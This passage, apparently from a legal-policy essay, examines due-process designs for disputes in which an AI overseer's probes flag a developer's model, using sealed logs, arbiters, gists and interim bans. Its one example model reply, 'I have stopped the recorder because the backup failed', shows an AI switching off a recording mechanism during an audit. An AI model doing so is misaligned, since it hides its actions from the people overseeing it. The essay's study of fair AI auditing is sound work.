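If only the arbiter reads the sealed log, the evidence behind the finding gets the independent check that was missing in Kadi's case. The design still fails the test in *AF (No 3)*, because the developer learns nothing new. It probably also fails the Houston test, unless the arbiter's expert reruns the probes on questions the developer helped write.

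Letting outside counsel read the log comes closest to a normal hearing, but if counsel can't discuss the evidence with their client, they have the same difficulty as special advocates. The House of Lords heard that special advocates can usually test whether evidence is reliable and consistent, but without the suspect's help they may not think of an innocent explanation or be able to support it. The design therefore also needs to give the developer a gist of the evidence, so that its engineers can help counsel respond.

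The sealed log also leaves the overseer at a disadvantage. In a control order case, the government has read its own secret evidence, but here the overseer makes the accusation having seen only one line. If only the developer's counsel can read the log, nobody will argue for the finding before the arbiter. The overseer should also have outside counsel present, under the same duty of secrecy.

### Whose secrets the log contains

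Governments usually withhold evidence from an accused person to protect their own sources. In a sealed log, that reason applies only to the overseer's methods, including its probes, simulated tools and grading instructions. Most of the log's secrets are the accused developer's own code, training records and model replies, so there is no reason to hide them from the developer.

The arbiter could return some entries to the developer at once because the developer has already seen them. In Rowstron's design, for example, these include every request for a file. The model's replies are harder to separate from the overseer's material. A reply such as "I have stopped the recorder because the backup failed" comes from the developer's model but also reveals the overseer's scenario. Outside counsel can read such a reply in full, and the developer can receive a gist.

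The overseer would also lose little by disclosing the six probes, since they are 0.1% of the 6,000 it ran and it could stop using them. It would lose more if they shared a technique with many others. If 300 probes rely on that technique, disclosure might spoil 5% of the test set. The overseer should have to give the arbiter this percentage before claiming that disclosure would ruin its methods.

Most of these secrets are also temporary. The overseer can release old probes once it has replaced its tests, while an intelligence source may need protection for life. Some probes would still be too dangerous to publish, such as one that leads a model to explain how to make a weapon.

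### The appearance of fairness

Critics could object that a sealed log makes a secret accusation look respectable. The overseer could point to the seal, the key holders and the arbiter while the developer learned nothing new. People might trust the findings more because the logs existed, even if nobody ever opened one.

This objection is right about a scheme in which only the arbiter reads the log and the developer gets no gist. Providing a gist with every finding would answer much of it, and so would publishing how often arbiters overturn findings. But a low rate could mean either that the agents are accurate or that the arbiters miss the agents' mistakes. To find out, the organisers could give arbiters practice logs with known errors. If the arbiters missed five of 20 errors, outsiders would have reason to distrust their other decisions. An overseer also shouldn't be allowed to cite an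 unopened log as evidence that its finding is correct.

### Delay and dangerous models

A developer with a dangerous model may want a dispute to last as long as possible. Keeping the finding in force during the dispute removes that incentive but harms innocent developers, so the arbiter has to compare the risk of suspending a correct finding with the risk of enforcing a wrong one.

Let *p* be the chance that the finding is correct, *H* the expected weekly harm if a faulty model stays on sale, and *L* the weekly loss to an innocent developer whose model is off the market. Keeping the restriction does less harm than lifting it if

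p × H > (1 − p) × L.

With *L* at $9 million and *p* at 90%, the restriction is justified if *H* is more than $1 million. If a second agent then rejects most of the six flags and *p* falls to 50%, *H* would have to exceed $9 million. Nobody can estimate these quantities precisely, especially the harm from a rare disaster, but because the threshold changes with *p*, the arbiter should reconsider the restriction after each check instead of fixing it until the end. A partial restriction, such as limiting the model to a few supervised customers, may be enough in the meantime.

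### Restrictions before the log is open

EU rules allow an interim ban before the developer can see the file, and the ban can harm the developer before anyone has read a transcript. A developer that wins its case after three months may already have lost its customers to a rival.

The 23-bit form would help because the developer would receive it with the finding and could respond the same day. The rules could also make an interim ban lapse after, say, 14 days unless the arbiter had examined the transcripts and renewed it. Compensating developers for false findings would bring the process closer to the one in *Mathews*, where back payments made a late hearing tolerable. Governments may refuse to pay compensation, since a single product delay could cost millions, but the parties to a voluntary audit can agree on a sum in advance.

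None of this fully answers the objection. If the risk is serious enough, a regulator may have to act on evidence that no outsider has tested, and some innocent developers will suffer for it.

### Companies and states

Companies and states can't go to prison, so perhaps they deserve less protection than a terrorism suspect. *Tariq v Home Office* (2011) offers some legal support for this. An immigration officer who had lost his security clearance was suing for discrimination, and the UK Supreme Court refused to extend the right to a gist to his case, in which his liberty wasn't at stake.

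Courts have given companies a good deal of protection. The D.C. Circuit ruled for Ralls in a case over property worth about $6 million, relying on an earlier decision that protected an organisation's small bank account. In 2010 the Court of Appeal in London applied the test from *AF (No 3)* to Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank under financial restrictions. The preamble to the European Commission's procedure for AI companies cites the right of "every person" to see their file.

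States have a weaker claim to due process in national courts. In *Price v. Libya* (2002), the D.C. Circuit held that a foreign state isn't a "person" under the US Constitution's Due Process Clause. By contrast, the EU's General Court held in 2013 that Bank Mellat could rely on fundamental rights even if it was part of the Iranian state. Such rights would have to come from the treaty in a dispute between rival governments.

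Due process also has a purpose that doesn't depend on who the accused is. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas described its goal as decisions that are both fair and accurate. Even if a company has no feelings, a false finding against it can still take a useful product from its customers. If one state falsely accuses a rival of cheating on a treaty, the treaty could end.
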